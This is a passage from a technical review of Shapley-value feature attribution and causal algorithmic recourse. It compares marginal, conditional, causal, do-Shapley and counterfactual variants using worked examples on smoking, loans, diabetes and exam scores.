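Rozenfeld explains this by comparing two causal graphs, one where the first feature affects the second and one where the second affects the first. A feature's conditional Shapley value is the average of the credits it would get under the two graphs. He concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and calls it "fundamentally flawed". He considers the marginal version's problems to be practical ones that come from sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

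For two features, the identity follows almost directly from the definition, since each graph corresponds to one of the two orders that a Shapley value averages over. Rozenfeld says that the conclusion holds for any number of features, but he derives it only for two. This result is a good reason not to read conditional values as effects. The objection is weaker when someone wants to know what each feature reveals about the prediction, because that is a question about correlation. Calling the other approach's fault "practical" understates it, since no amount of data will include a twelve-year-old with a driving licence.

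*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) takes the more useful view that each version is right for a different question. Chen and colleagues had already proposed using the marginal version to explain a model and the conditional version to explore the data. Frye and colleagues showed how the second use works. If a model has learned the true probabilities, its conditional v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S. To check this on survey data about drug use, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten.

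The dispute is unresolved, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, sets out both positions and describes a compromise that limits marginal averaging to plausible rows. The marginal version is more established in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default, while existing packages for conditional importance offer no confidence intervals with established guarantees. People may also find simple versions easier to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws each absent feature independently, which breaks even more of the correlations in the data.

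### Credits and real effects

Neither version has any information about the outcome that the model lacks. Three tables of patients show what follows from this. In the first, the hospital records smoking and staining, and the best model uses smoking alone. In the second, it records staining and lighters but not smoking. In the third, it records smoking and the tar in patients' lungs. Suppose that there tar equals smoking plus noise of variance 1, that lung damage equals tar plus further noise, and that the best model therefore uses tar alone. Consider a patient for whom every recorded feature is 2 units above average:

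| Columns in the table | Feature | Marginal credit | Conditional credit | Real effect of those 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, staining | Staining | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Staining, lighters | Staining | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Smoking, tar | Smoking | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The marginal version is right in the first row, where the common cause is a column in the data. In the second row, where the common cause is hidden, both versions attribute the same false effect to staining. Switching versions would not fix this, because the error is already in the model's weights. In the last row, the marginal version gives smoking no effect, although smoking causes the tar in the lungs, and the conditional version gives it half of its real effect.

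The back-door adjustment formula explains the marginal column. Suppose a model has learned the true average outcome for every combination of features. Fixing one feature and averaging the output over the overall distribution of the other columns then applies the formula to the real outcome, with all the other columns as the adjustment set. The result is the real effect of setting the feature if the other columns satisfy the back-door criterion. They do for staining in the first table. In the second, lighters don't block the path through smoking, and in the third, smoking affects tar. The same calculation can therefore give a real effect for one feature and a false one for another, and telling which is which requires a causal graph.

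Cheng and colleagues' theorem about direct causes applies only to tables without hidden variables, but they also analyse what happens when some direct causes are hidden. They prove that some of the resulting false alarms, such as hours spent at a dye works, are statistically independent of the outcome, so an independence test identifies them. The test would not remove staining, which is correlated with lung damage.

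### Tests against known effects

Many researchers read Shapley values as facts about the world anyway. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on slightly altered copies of a case. In 42% of the papers, the scores were used to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model, such as that a feature has a positive effect on customer satisfaction. Another 15% used ambiguous language.

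Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions would be right. They simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a known linear rule for approval, and trained a neural network that was 86% accurate. For 100 applicants, they compared SHAP and LIME scores with the true marginal effects, meaning how much the outcome changes with each feature (this is unrelated to marginal averaging). They checked whether the scores had the right signs, ranked the features correctly, and picked out the most important ones. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and rankings. LIME did better on all three measures, but not well.

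A repeat of the test used 100 simulated datasets with 3 to 100 independent features and no noise in the outcomes. The models' accuracy ranged from 82% to 99%. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time, and LIME got it right about half the time.

Much of SHAP's failure comes from the comparison itself. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value has the opposite sign to its coefficient whenever the feature is below its mean. John, a simulated applicant, had no late payments, and SHAP gave late payments the largest positive score. That describes the model reasonably, since having no late payments counts in his favour. The score would mislead only a reader who takes it to mean that late payments help, but many of the business papers interpret such scores that way.

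When the researchers divided each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its mean, the average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one rose from near 0 to about 0.6. Even when the network separated approved from rejected applicants almost perfectly, the signs were sometimes wrong. Correlation between features accounted for part of the remaining error. In the original data, the credit score depended on other columns, and married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner. After the researchers made these features independent, both SHAP and LIME ranked the features more accurately, and LIME's average correlation with the true ranking rose by about 0.2.

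These tests were lenient because the table included every feature that mattered, so no hidden common cause could give credit to a harmless proxy. The researchers also tried their corrections on real home loan data from Boston and found better agreement with an earlier econometric study. But the benchmark was a set of logistic regression coefficients, which a hidden common cause could also bias.

Even how much a model relies on each feature can be hard to recover. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, a 2026 audit of heart disease models, applied SHAP and LIME to a transparent model whose exact feature importances were known. The rank correlation between those importances and the estimates from SHAP's general-purpose algorithm was 0.72 with 25 explained cases and 0.87 with 500, where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME's correlation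 levelled off at about 0.63 as more cases were explained, and it missed roughly half of the ten most important features. These are errors in describing the model itself, so they add to any mismatch between the model and the world.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example with a known causal structure, in which X affects M, M affects Y, and a model predicts M from X and Y. The best model gives X and Y equal weight because Y, an effect of M, is as useful for predicting M as X, its cause. When X and Y both equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Y's share of that 0.5 is about 0.19 under conditional Shapley values and 0.25 under marginal ones, although changing Y would not change M. Even under a version that uses the causal graph, Y's share is 0.125, because the model being explained still relies on Y.

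*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) shows the opposite error in a simulated process that sets salaries. A variable A affects salary only through two others, E and S. Marginal values give A zero for every combination of features, while conditional values pick up associations that aren't effects of A. Crediting A correctly requires knowing that changing it would also change E and S, and a model trained to predict salary from the three columns contains no information about that.

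## Shapley values computed from a causal graph

A causal graph records which features affect which others, and since 2019 researchers have proposed several ways of using one to compute Shapley values. Some of these methods use a graph of the features alone, while others also require information about how the features relate to the outcome. Only the second kind can address a hidden common cause of a feature and the outcome.

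### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, kept the Shapley formula and changed the value function to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The value of a feature set S is the model's average output when someone intervenes to set the features in S and the remaining features respond as they would in the real world. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so if season affects temperature, setting the season also changes the temperature that the model receives. Janzing and colleagues had earlier intervened on the model's inputs, where changing one entry never changes another.

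The main example is a model with two features, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂, which ignores the first. Both features average zero, and among cases with a given x₁ the second feature averages αx₁. Let β = 2, α = 0.5 and x₁ = x₂ = 1. The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the credits for the two features must add up to the difference, 2.

Suppose the first feature affects the second, as season affects temperature. Setting x₁ to 1 raises the average of the second feature to 0.5, so v({1}) = 2 × 0.5 = 1. Setting x₂ to 1 gives v({2}) = 2, and setting both also gives 2. The first feature contributes 1 if it is set before the second and 0 if it is set after, for an average of 0.5. The second feature contributes 2 if it is set before the first and 1 if it is set after, for an average of 1.5.

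Now suppose the features are correlated only because of a common cause. Setting the first feature then leaves the second one alone, so v({1}) = 0, and the credits are 0 and 2. Two other causal structures can produce the same correlation:

| Why the features are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first affects the second | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| The second affects the first | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
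| A common cause affects both | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| Each affects the other | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |

The marginal and conditional columns don't change from row to row, because both versions use only the distribution of the features, which is the same in all four. Obesity and sleep apnea illustrate the last two rows. A genetic predisposition might cause both, or each might make the other worse. If a model predicts hours of sleep from apnea alone, obesity deserves credit only in the second case.

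Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average output when feature i is set to its value in the model's formula and the features still unknown keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the intervention changes the distribution of those unknown features. In the first row of the table, the first feature's credit of 0.5 is entirely indirect, since the formula doesn't contain x₁, and the second feature's credit is entirely direct. Marginal values include only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker gets no credit if the model uses only its consequences.

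### Declaring where a correlation comes from

Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph of their columns, but the method of Heskes and colleagues does not require one. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the correlations within each group come from a common cause or from mutual influence. These choices define a causal chain graph, which has arrows between groups and undirected links within them.

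To compute v(S), the software goes through the groups in causal order and draws values for the features outside S. If τ is a group, it draws from one of two distributions:

common cause: P(features of τ outside S | earlier groups)

mutual influence: P(features of τ outside S | earlier groups, features of τ in S)

Multiplying these distributions over all the groups gives the distribution of the unknown features after the intervention. The only difference is whether the known members of a group help determine the unknown ones. When the members share a common cause, the known ones don't, because setting a feature cuts it off from that cause.

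The marginal and conditional versions are two extreme cases of this formula. When the user puts all the features in one group, the causal values equal the marginal ones if the user declares a common cause, and the conditional ones if the user declares mutual influence. An analyst who uses either of the older versions as a guide to the effects of real features therefore assumes one of these two structures for the whole table, usually without saying so.

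The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) offers these calculations and requires the same declarations. Users can't confirm these declarations from the data, since all four structures in the table above fit the same records. They can declare a common cause within a group but not between groups, so the formula treats any correlation between an earlier and a later group as an effect of the earlier one. If a hidden variable affects a feature in each group, the formula wrongly counts part of its influence as an effect of the earlier group.

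### Two days at 13 degrees

The main test on real data used bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Heskes and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model to predict daily rentals from seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two season variables, temperature, "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity. In the causal order, they put the number of days first, the season second and the weather third. They assumed that the two season variables shared a common cause and that the four weather variables influenced one another.

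On 10 October 2012 the temperature was 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 °C and the model predicted 6,241. That is cool for October in Washington but warm for December. The marginal values explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal values credited both season and temperature, and their explanations for the two days differed.

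Heskes and colleagues argue that the second kind of explanation is more natural, citing psychological research in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. This is reasonable, but the bike data include no correct explanation to check it against, and they say user studies are still needed. The comparison shows that the causal order can change an explanation substantially even when the model and its predictions stay the same.

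### Fixing the order of the features

An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), leaves the value function alone but lets the user give some orders of adding features more weight than others. The user can emphasise root causes by keeping only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, or immediate causes by keeping only those in which effects come first. The credits still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but two features that carry the same information no longer have to get the same credit.

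They tested this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race had to come before the eight other features, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. The asymmetric values attributed about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy to sex. That is more than it sounds, since always guessing the lower income would be right for 76% of people.

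The order changes how credit is split in the example of smoking and tar, where the model uses only tar. For a patient who is 2 units above average on both, the prediction is 2 above average. The credits for smoking and tar are 0 and 2 under the marginal version, 1 and 1 under the causal version, and 2 and 0 under the asymmetric version with smoking first. In reality, 2 more units of smoking would raise lung damage by 2, and so would 2 more units of tar. The credits can't match both effects, because they have to add up to 2. A Shapley value is a share of a total, so even with a correct graph it can differ from the effect of changing the feature.

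Asymmetric values use conditional averages, so they can't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. In the two-feature example, they give 0.5 and 1.5 in both cases, even though the first feature has no effect on the prediction when the correlation comes from a common cause.

They can also change abruptly when the user adds an arrow for an effect of zero strength. Suppose two fair coins are independent, and a model outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average output is 1/2. When the coins differ, knowing either coin alone leaves the average at 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever coin comes second contributes 1/2, so averaging over the two orders gives each coin an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If the user adds a zero-strength arrow from the first coin to the second, only the order that starts with the first coin remains, and the values become 0 and 1/2, or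 1/2 and 0 if the arrow points the other way.

Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in simulations with trained neural networks. Causal values that average over all orders stay at 1/4 each, which makes them safer when the analyst is unsure about a weak arrow. Heskes and colleagues still think asymmetric values may be preferable when the features have a clear order in time, because people often assign the most credit or blame to the root cause.

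### Putting the outcome in the graph

All the values so far divide up a prediction. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, divide up the real outcome instead. Their do-Shapley values use

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

with Y where Heskes and colleagues had f(X). If Y happens to be the output of a model, the two definitions coincide. If it is lung damage or a customer's decision to stay, there is no formula that an analyst can run on new inputs, so the values must come from records and a causal graph.

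Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only credits that meet four conditions. The credits add up to the effect of setting all the features together. A feature that has no effect on the outcome, whatever the other features are set to, gets zero. Two features with the same effects in every context get equal credit. The credits for any subset of features approximate the effect of setting that subset, using a weighted least-squares fit. Conditional Shapley values fail the second condition because they can give a feature credit for correlation alone.

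Computing v(S) without experiments is difficult. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded columns determine it. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a video streaming company wants to know what keeps its customers. Suppose it gives discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, but doesn't record why they seem likely to. Discounts may affect whether customers stay, but the unrecorded reason is also a common cause of both. Without further assumptions, the effect of a discount isn't identifiable, because the company can't separate it from the effect of that hidden cause.

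A two-headed arrow in a causal graph often represents a hidden common cause of the variables it connects. Jung and colleagues show that all the do-Shapley values are identifiable if no variable is connected to one of its direct effects by a path of two-headed arrows. This condition allows a hidden variable to affect two features if neither feature affects the other and no other hidden causes link them to their effects.

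*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any group of them. The analyst therefore needs to check only the d individual features, not all 2ᵈ subsets, and can do so before training anything. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* shows how to estimate the values by fitting one structural causal model and computing all the interventions from it. The model may include hidden common causes, as long as the effects in question are identifiable.

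Jung and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data from three known graphs. The outcome was 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise. Estimates from their most robust method had rank correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true do-Shapley values. For conditional Shapley values, the correlations were −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52, so these values tended to rank the features in the wrong order on two of the three graphs. The differences are large, but the estimators were given the correct graph, the input that an analyst with real data is least likely to have.

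### Explaining one person's outcome

A do-Shapley value averages over everyone, including people for whom a feature works differently. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) instead ask what would have happened to a particular person if some of their features had been different. To compute counterfactual Shapley values, they first use the person's recorded features and outcome to work out which values of the hidden variables are possible. They then replace some of the person's features with values drawn from the population, while keeping the hidden variables fixed. The resulting change in the outcome is the joint effect of those features, which they divide among the features in the usual Shapley way.

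In one of their examples, a hidden common cause makes shark attacks and ice cream sales either both high or both low, and a shop's profit depends only on sales. When all three are high, the conditional Shapley value for shark attacks is 1/4, while the do-Shapley value is correctly 0. The hidden cause does not distort the do-Shapley value because it affects profit only through sales, which the table records.

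The do-Shapley value also gives a wrong answer in a second example. Alice, a student, slept well before an exam, got a high score and did well in the class. Her class result depends only on her exam score, and her study habits are hidden. In this simulated class, the students who sleep well are exactly those with good study habits. Sleep would help some students with poor habits, but it makes no difference to those with good ones. Since Alice slept well, she must have good habits, so her sleep did not contribute to her result.

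Half of all students do well, but if everyone slept well, three quarters would. Setting sleep first therefore adds 0.25, and setting it after the exam score adds nothing, so its do-Shapley value is 0.125. The exam score gets the remaining 0.375. The counterfactual values are 0 for sleep and 0.5 for the exam score. Both sets of values are correct, but for different questions. A school deciding whether to encourage sleep needs the average over students, while Alice needs the values for her own case.

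Computing counterfactual Shapley values requires even more knowledge than computing do-Shapley values. Lee and colleagues prove that, if every variable is binary and every combination of values can occur, observational data alone provide no information about any counterfactual Shapley value.

Even experiments may not be enough to determine a feature's counterfactual value. Suppose an investor bets that a stock will rise or that it will fall, the stock is equally likely to do either, and the investor makes a profit. The other bet would have made a loss, so the choice deserves credit, and its counterfactual value is 1/2. If the investor had only tossed a coin unrelated to the profit, the coin's value would be 0. Yet in a randomised experiment, either bet leads to a profit half the time, and so does either side of the coin. Both do-Shapley values are therefore 0, and this evidence can only place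 the counterfactual value between 0 and 1/2. Lee and colleagues' algorithm searches for the highest and lowest values compatible with a graph and the available data.

### Collider bias and cc-Shapley values

In the breakfast example, carbohydrate intake and diabetes are independent, but they become correlated among patients with the same glucose reading. An attribution that adds breakfast after the glucose reading gives breakfast credit for this correlation, a distortion statisticians call collider bias.

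Martin and Haufe specify that 15% of patients have diabetes, that carbohydrate intake averages 60 units with a standard deviation of 25, and that the noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with a reading of 125, the reading alone implies a 7% probability of diabetes. That probability rises to 99.8% if the patient ate nothing, because breakfast can't explain the high reading, and falls to almost zero if the patient ate 100 units.

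Breakfast alone doesn't change the probability, so its ordinary Shapley value is half the change it makes once the reading is known. This value is +0.46 for the patient who ate nothing and −0.04 for the one who ate 100 units. A reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, treat the feature under study differently from the features already added, which they call the context. They set the context from outside but only observe the feature under study. With context S, feature j contributes

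E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and its cc-Shapley value averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose reading from outside cuts it off from both breakfast and diabetes, so it is no longer a collider that the calculation holds fixed. Breakfast then contributes nothing in either order, and its cc-Shapley value is zero for every patient. More generally, Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if the graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

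The glucose reading keeps its ordinary Shapley value, which is 0.39 for the patient who ate nothing, because nothing else in the example affects breakfast, so setting breakfast is equivalent to observing it. The ordinary values of 0.46 for breakfast and 0.39 for glucose add up to 0.85, the difference between this patient's probability of diabetes and the average of 15%. The cc-Shapley values add up to only 0.39. Martin and Haufe accept this shortfall, which results from treating the context differently from the feature under study. If they observed the context too, instead of setting it, breakfast would again get credit merely for removing noise from the glucose reading.

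The cc-Shapley paper also explains why its method, unlike do-Shapley values, does not set every feature from outside. Neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes, so do-Shapley values would give both zero. That is the right answer for someone who wants to prevent diabetes, but useless for someone who wants to know which measurements help to diagnose it, which is the kind of question cc-Shapley values are meant to answer.

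In a more complicated simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values were negative. This was again due to collider bias, through two blood sugar measurements. The cc-Shapley values were positive.

Martin and Haufe then used a real dataset of protein levels in cells, with a published causal graph, and took the level of one protein as the outcome. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive correlation with the outcome on its own. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the benchmark is a simple correlation. The cc-Shapley values' agreement with it suggests that collider bias is gone, but a correlation can also come from a common cause.

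The method also takes a lot of computation. It fits two models for each combination of feature and context, and the number of contexts doubles with every added column.

### The versions compared on one patient

The smoking example shows how these methods handle a hidden common cause of the features and the outcome. Smoking is missing from the table, the model is f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/3, and neither staining nor lighters affect the lungs. A patient whose fingers are 1 unit more stained than average and who carries an average number of lighters has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the prediction is 1/3 above average.

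| Version | Staining | Lighters | What it divides up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/3 | 0 | the prediction |
| Conditional | 5/12 | −1/12 | the prediction |
| Causal, common cause declared | 1/3 | 0 | the prediction |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | the effect on lung damage |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | the effect on this patient's lung damage |
| cc-Shapley | 1/2 | 0 | nothing: the credits need not add up |

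In the causal row, staining still gets 1/3, even though the user has correctly declared that staining and lighters share a common cause. The declaration describes the correlation between the two features, but the false effect comes from the weights of 1/3, which the model learned because smoking also damages the lungs. A causal graph over the features cannot undo those weights, because it describes how the inputs would respond to an intervention, and the calculation then feeds those inputs into the same model.

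The do-Shapley values are correct, but the zeros come from the graph, not from the records. The analyst had to leave out the arrows from staining and lighters to lung damage. To see how much depends on this, suppose that staining and lighters really did harm the lungs:

Y = X₁/3 + X₂/3 + noise

If the noise is independent of both features and has variance 4/3, the table of staining, lighters and lung damage has the same distribution as before. The do-Shapley values in this second world are 1/3 and 0, the same as the marginal ones. The analyst could not tell which world is real from any amount of data on these three columns. If the analyst includes the arrows and also allows for hidden smoking, the do-Shapley values are not identifiable from the table.

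Learning the graph from the same table doesn't solve this problem. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses a causal discovery algorithm to find a graph, draws each missing feature's value based on its direct causes, and scales the credits by each feature's estimated total effect on the outcome. It estimates these effects with the IDA algorithm, which assumes no hidden common causes. In the smoking example, each pair of columns stays correlated when the third is held fixed, so a graph without hidden variables must connect staining directly to lung damage, in one direction or the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists the effect of unobserved confounding on attributions as an open question.

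The cc-Shapley value for staining is larger than the marginal one. Observing one extra unit of staining raises expected lung damage by 1/2, because stained fingers suggest heavier smoking. Setting the number of lighters from outside doesn't change this increase, so staining contributes 1/2 in both orders. Martin and Haufe assume that there are no hidden common causes, so this example doesn't meet their method's conditions, and computing the value requires the true equations.

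But the association remains even when the assumption holds. Suppose the table records only smoking and staining, and the patient is 1 unit above average on both. Staining contributes 1/2 when it comes first and 0 once smoking is set, so its cc-Shapley value is 1/4, the same as its conditional Shapley value. Its marginal and causal Shapley values are both 0, because the model now uses only smoking.

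The earlier dye works example shows that cc-Shapley values remove one kind of false credit but not the other. Smoking is again hidden, dye work also stains fingers, and the model gives hours spent at the dye works a weight of −0.2. For someone with 1 unit more hours than average, the marginal value is −0.2, although the hours are unrelated to lung damage. The cc-Shapley value is 0, because the false credit came from holding staining, a collider, fixed. Staining still has a cc-Shapley value of 1/3 per unit because it is correlated with lung damage through smoking.

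## Counterfactual explanations and advice on what to change

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way of finding counterfactual explanations, which is to search for the smallest change in the features that would have led to a different decision. If x is the row of an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan, this nearest-change method finds the row x′ that solves

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ approval threshold

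The bank can then tell the applicant, for example, that it would have approved the same application with an income of 33,000. This is true of the model whatever causes the features, because anyone with access to f can check it by running f on x′. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) therefore regards counterfactual explanations without a causal model mainly as a tool for auditing. For instance, if changing only an applicant's country of origin flips the decision, an auditor has found something important.

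The nearest-change method finds x′, but applicants may not be able to reach it in real life. The method gives good advice if they can change each feature separately while the others stay as they are, which assumes that no feature causally affects another. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) note in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that much of the literature on recourse relies on this assumption. The assumption often fails in practice. For example, advice to increase both salary and savings ignores that savings depend on salary. Budde and colleagues add that some people can raise their savings directly, by selling possessions, while others can do so only by earning more.

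A common cause can make such advice go wrong in two ways. The applicant may follow it and get another refusal, because changing one feature also changed others. Or the bank may approve the new application although the applicant is no more likely to repay, because the changed feature is a proxy.

### A raise that also raises spending

Plečko and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a bank that approves a loan if income minus spending is at least 1, with both variables in standardised units that average zero. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the difference is only 0.5 and the bank refuses. If income is the only feature the applicant can change, then according to the nearest-change method, an extra 0.5 of income is enough.

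But people who earn more tend to spend more. Suppose that the equation for spending is

spending = α · income + noise

A raise of δ then increases spending by αδ, so the gap grows by only (1 − α)δ. It has to grow by 0.5, so the smallest sufficient raise is

δ = 1 / (2(1 − α))

(The inequality printed in the paper has a sign error, but the solution is correct.)

| Extra spending per unit of extra income (α) | Raise needed |
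|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 or more | no raise is enough |

At α = 0.5, an applicant who follows the nearest-change advice ends up with an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.75. The gap is 0.75, and the bank refuses again.

If the applicant can control spending too, the nearest approved row by straight-line distance has an income of 1.25 and spending of 0.25. Reaching that row leads to approval whatever α is, because the model uses only income and spending. But the distance doesn't reflect all the effort required. At α = 0.5, raising income by 0.25 would push spending up to 0.625, so the applicant would have to cut spending by 0.375, rather than 0.25, to reach the row.

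### The same records with a hidden common cause

Income and spending could also be correlated because of a common cause. Suppose that pay and prices are both higher in expensive cities, and that the bank doesn't record where applicants live. If C is the cost of living, the equations might be

income = C + e₁

spending = C + e₂

Let C have variance 0.5, e₁ variance 0.5 and e₂ variance 0.75, all independent and normally distributed. Income then has variance 1, spending has variance 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5. The earlier model with α = 0.5, where income and the noise each have variance 1, gives the same three numbers. Since all the variables are normally distributed, the two models produce the same distribution of data, and we can't use past applications to tell them apart, however many we have.

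The two causal structures still call for different advice. If income affects spending, the applicant needs a raise of 1.0. If both depend on the cost of living, C, a raise of 0.5 from the current employer is enough, because it leaves spending unchanged. Moving to a more expensive city for a better-paid job would change C rather than income alone. The increase in C adds the same amount to income and spending, so the gap stays at 0.5 however large the new salary is.

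Mixtures of the two explanations also fit the data. For example, each unit of income might increase spending by 0.8, while a hidden trait such as self-discipline makes people earn more and spend less. With suitable variances, this again gives a covariance of 0.5, and the applicant needs a raise of 2.5. In a linear model with normal noise, the same records are compatible with every value of the causal effect, so any row of the table above could be correct. To choose between them, the bank needs outside knowledge or an experiment, such as tracking the spending of people who get a raise at random.

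### Working out what would happen to one person

Causal recourse, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera introduced in 2021, replaces the search for the nearest row with a search for the cheapest action. It represents an action as an intervention, do(X_I = θ), which sets the features in a chosen group I to the values θ. The action must lead to approval after the other features have responded. Predicting that response for a particular person takes three steps, which König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, summarise:

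1. Infer the person's noise terms from their recorded features.
2. Intervene, replacing the equations of the features that the person changes with constants.
3. Recompute the other features with the same noise terms.

In the model where spending is half of income plus noise, the applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5, so their noise term for spending is 0.5 − 0.5 · 1 = 0. Setting income to 2 gives spending of 0.5 · 2 + 0 = 1, so the gap between income and spending is exactly 1. Another applicant with the same original income spends 0.9, so their noise term is 0.4. They need an income of 2.8 to reach the same gap, because their spending would then be 0.5 · 2.8 + 0.4 = 1.8. Keeping the noise term fixed preserves the effect of whatever makes this person spend more than others with the same income.

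A hidden common cause disrupts the first step. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) represents it as a dependence between noise terms. In the cost-of-living model, the noise in income is C + e₁ and the noise in spending is C + e₂, so the two are correlated through C. If they were independent, an analyst could estimate the effect of income on spending by regressing spending on income. Here that regression gives a slope of 0.5, although the real effect is zero. The analyst would infer a noise term of 0 for the applicant when it is really 0.5, and would predict that an income of 2 leads to spending of 1, when spending would actually stay at 0.5.

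Comparing the applicant with people who already have the new features can give the wrong chance of approval, so it can't replace the three steps. Plečko and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no features and a model that approves anyone who has at least three of them. The first feature could be a job and the third a workplace pension, which nobody has without a job and half of people would have with one. An applicant who has none of the four finds a job and acquires the fourth feature. The model approves nobody who has only those two features, so the comparison gives the applicant no chance of approval. But the applicant lacked a pension because they had no job, so the analyst can't infer from its absence whether a job would bring one. The three steps correctly give a one-half chance of approval.

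Even when there is no hidden common cause and the graph is correct, the data may not determine the answer. Another example from the same paper has a yes-or-no feature X, such as having taken a budgeting course, that affects a score W. The bank approves anyone with W of at least 1. In one model, the course adds 1 to everybody's score:

W = X + u

In the other model, the score is u without the course and 1 − u with it, so the course helps people with the lowest scores most and harms those who would score above 0.5 without it. If u follows a normal distribution centred on zero, scores in both models average 0 without the course and 1 with it, with the same spread, so a randomised trial of the course would give identical results. But an applicant who has not taken the course and has a score of 0.5 would rise to 1.5 in the first model and stay at 0.5 in the second.

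Analysts often get a single answer by assuming that each feature equals a function of its causes plus noise, which rules out the second model. That assumption may be reasonable for a budgeting course, but the data can't confirm it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) concluded that without complete knowledge of the true structural causal model, nobody can guarantee that an action will work. Methods that gave a high probability of success rather than a guarantee still required a graph without hidden common causes, and the survey listed dropping that requirement as a direction for future research.

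### What changes between two attempts

The three steps keep a person's noise terms fixed, as if the new application happened in the same circumstances as the old one. Real applicants try again weeks or years later, so Plečko and colleagues split each noise term into a part that stays with the person and a part that is redrawn at random.

Their main example is an exam. A student's score is

T = X + 2 · ability − stress + sleep

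where X is 1 if the student attended office hours and 0 if not. The other three variables are unrecorded, independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and a score of at least 1 is a pass. A student who did not attend scored 0. If the noise terms stay fixed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, and the student would be certain to pass.

Now suppose that ability stays the same but stress and sleep change. The total noise has variance 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, of which ability contributes 4. Given that the total was 0 in the first exam, it averages 0 in the second, with variance 6 − 4²/6 = 10/3. A student who attends office hours therefore has a 50% chance of passing, while a student who changes nothing has a 29% chance, because the next fortnight may be less stressful. If all the noise terms stayed fixed, the advice would raise the chance of passing from 0 to 100%.

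Office hours help everyone by the same amount in this model, but students with the same score can have different chances of passing the second time. A student with an ability of 1 who was stressed (1) and short of sleep (−1) also scored 0. With office hours, this student would have a 92% chance of passing. (The paper gives 76% because its calculation omits the factor of 2 on ability.) The records contain only the score, so an adviser can't distinguish this student from the others who scored 0.

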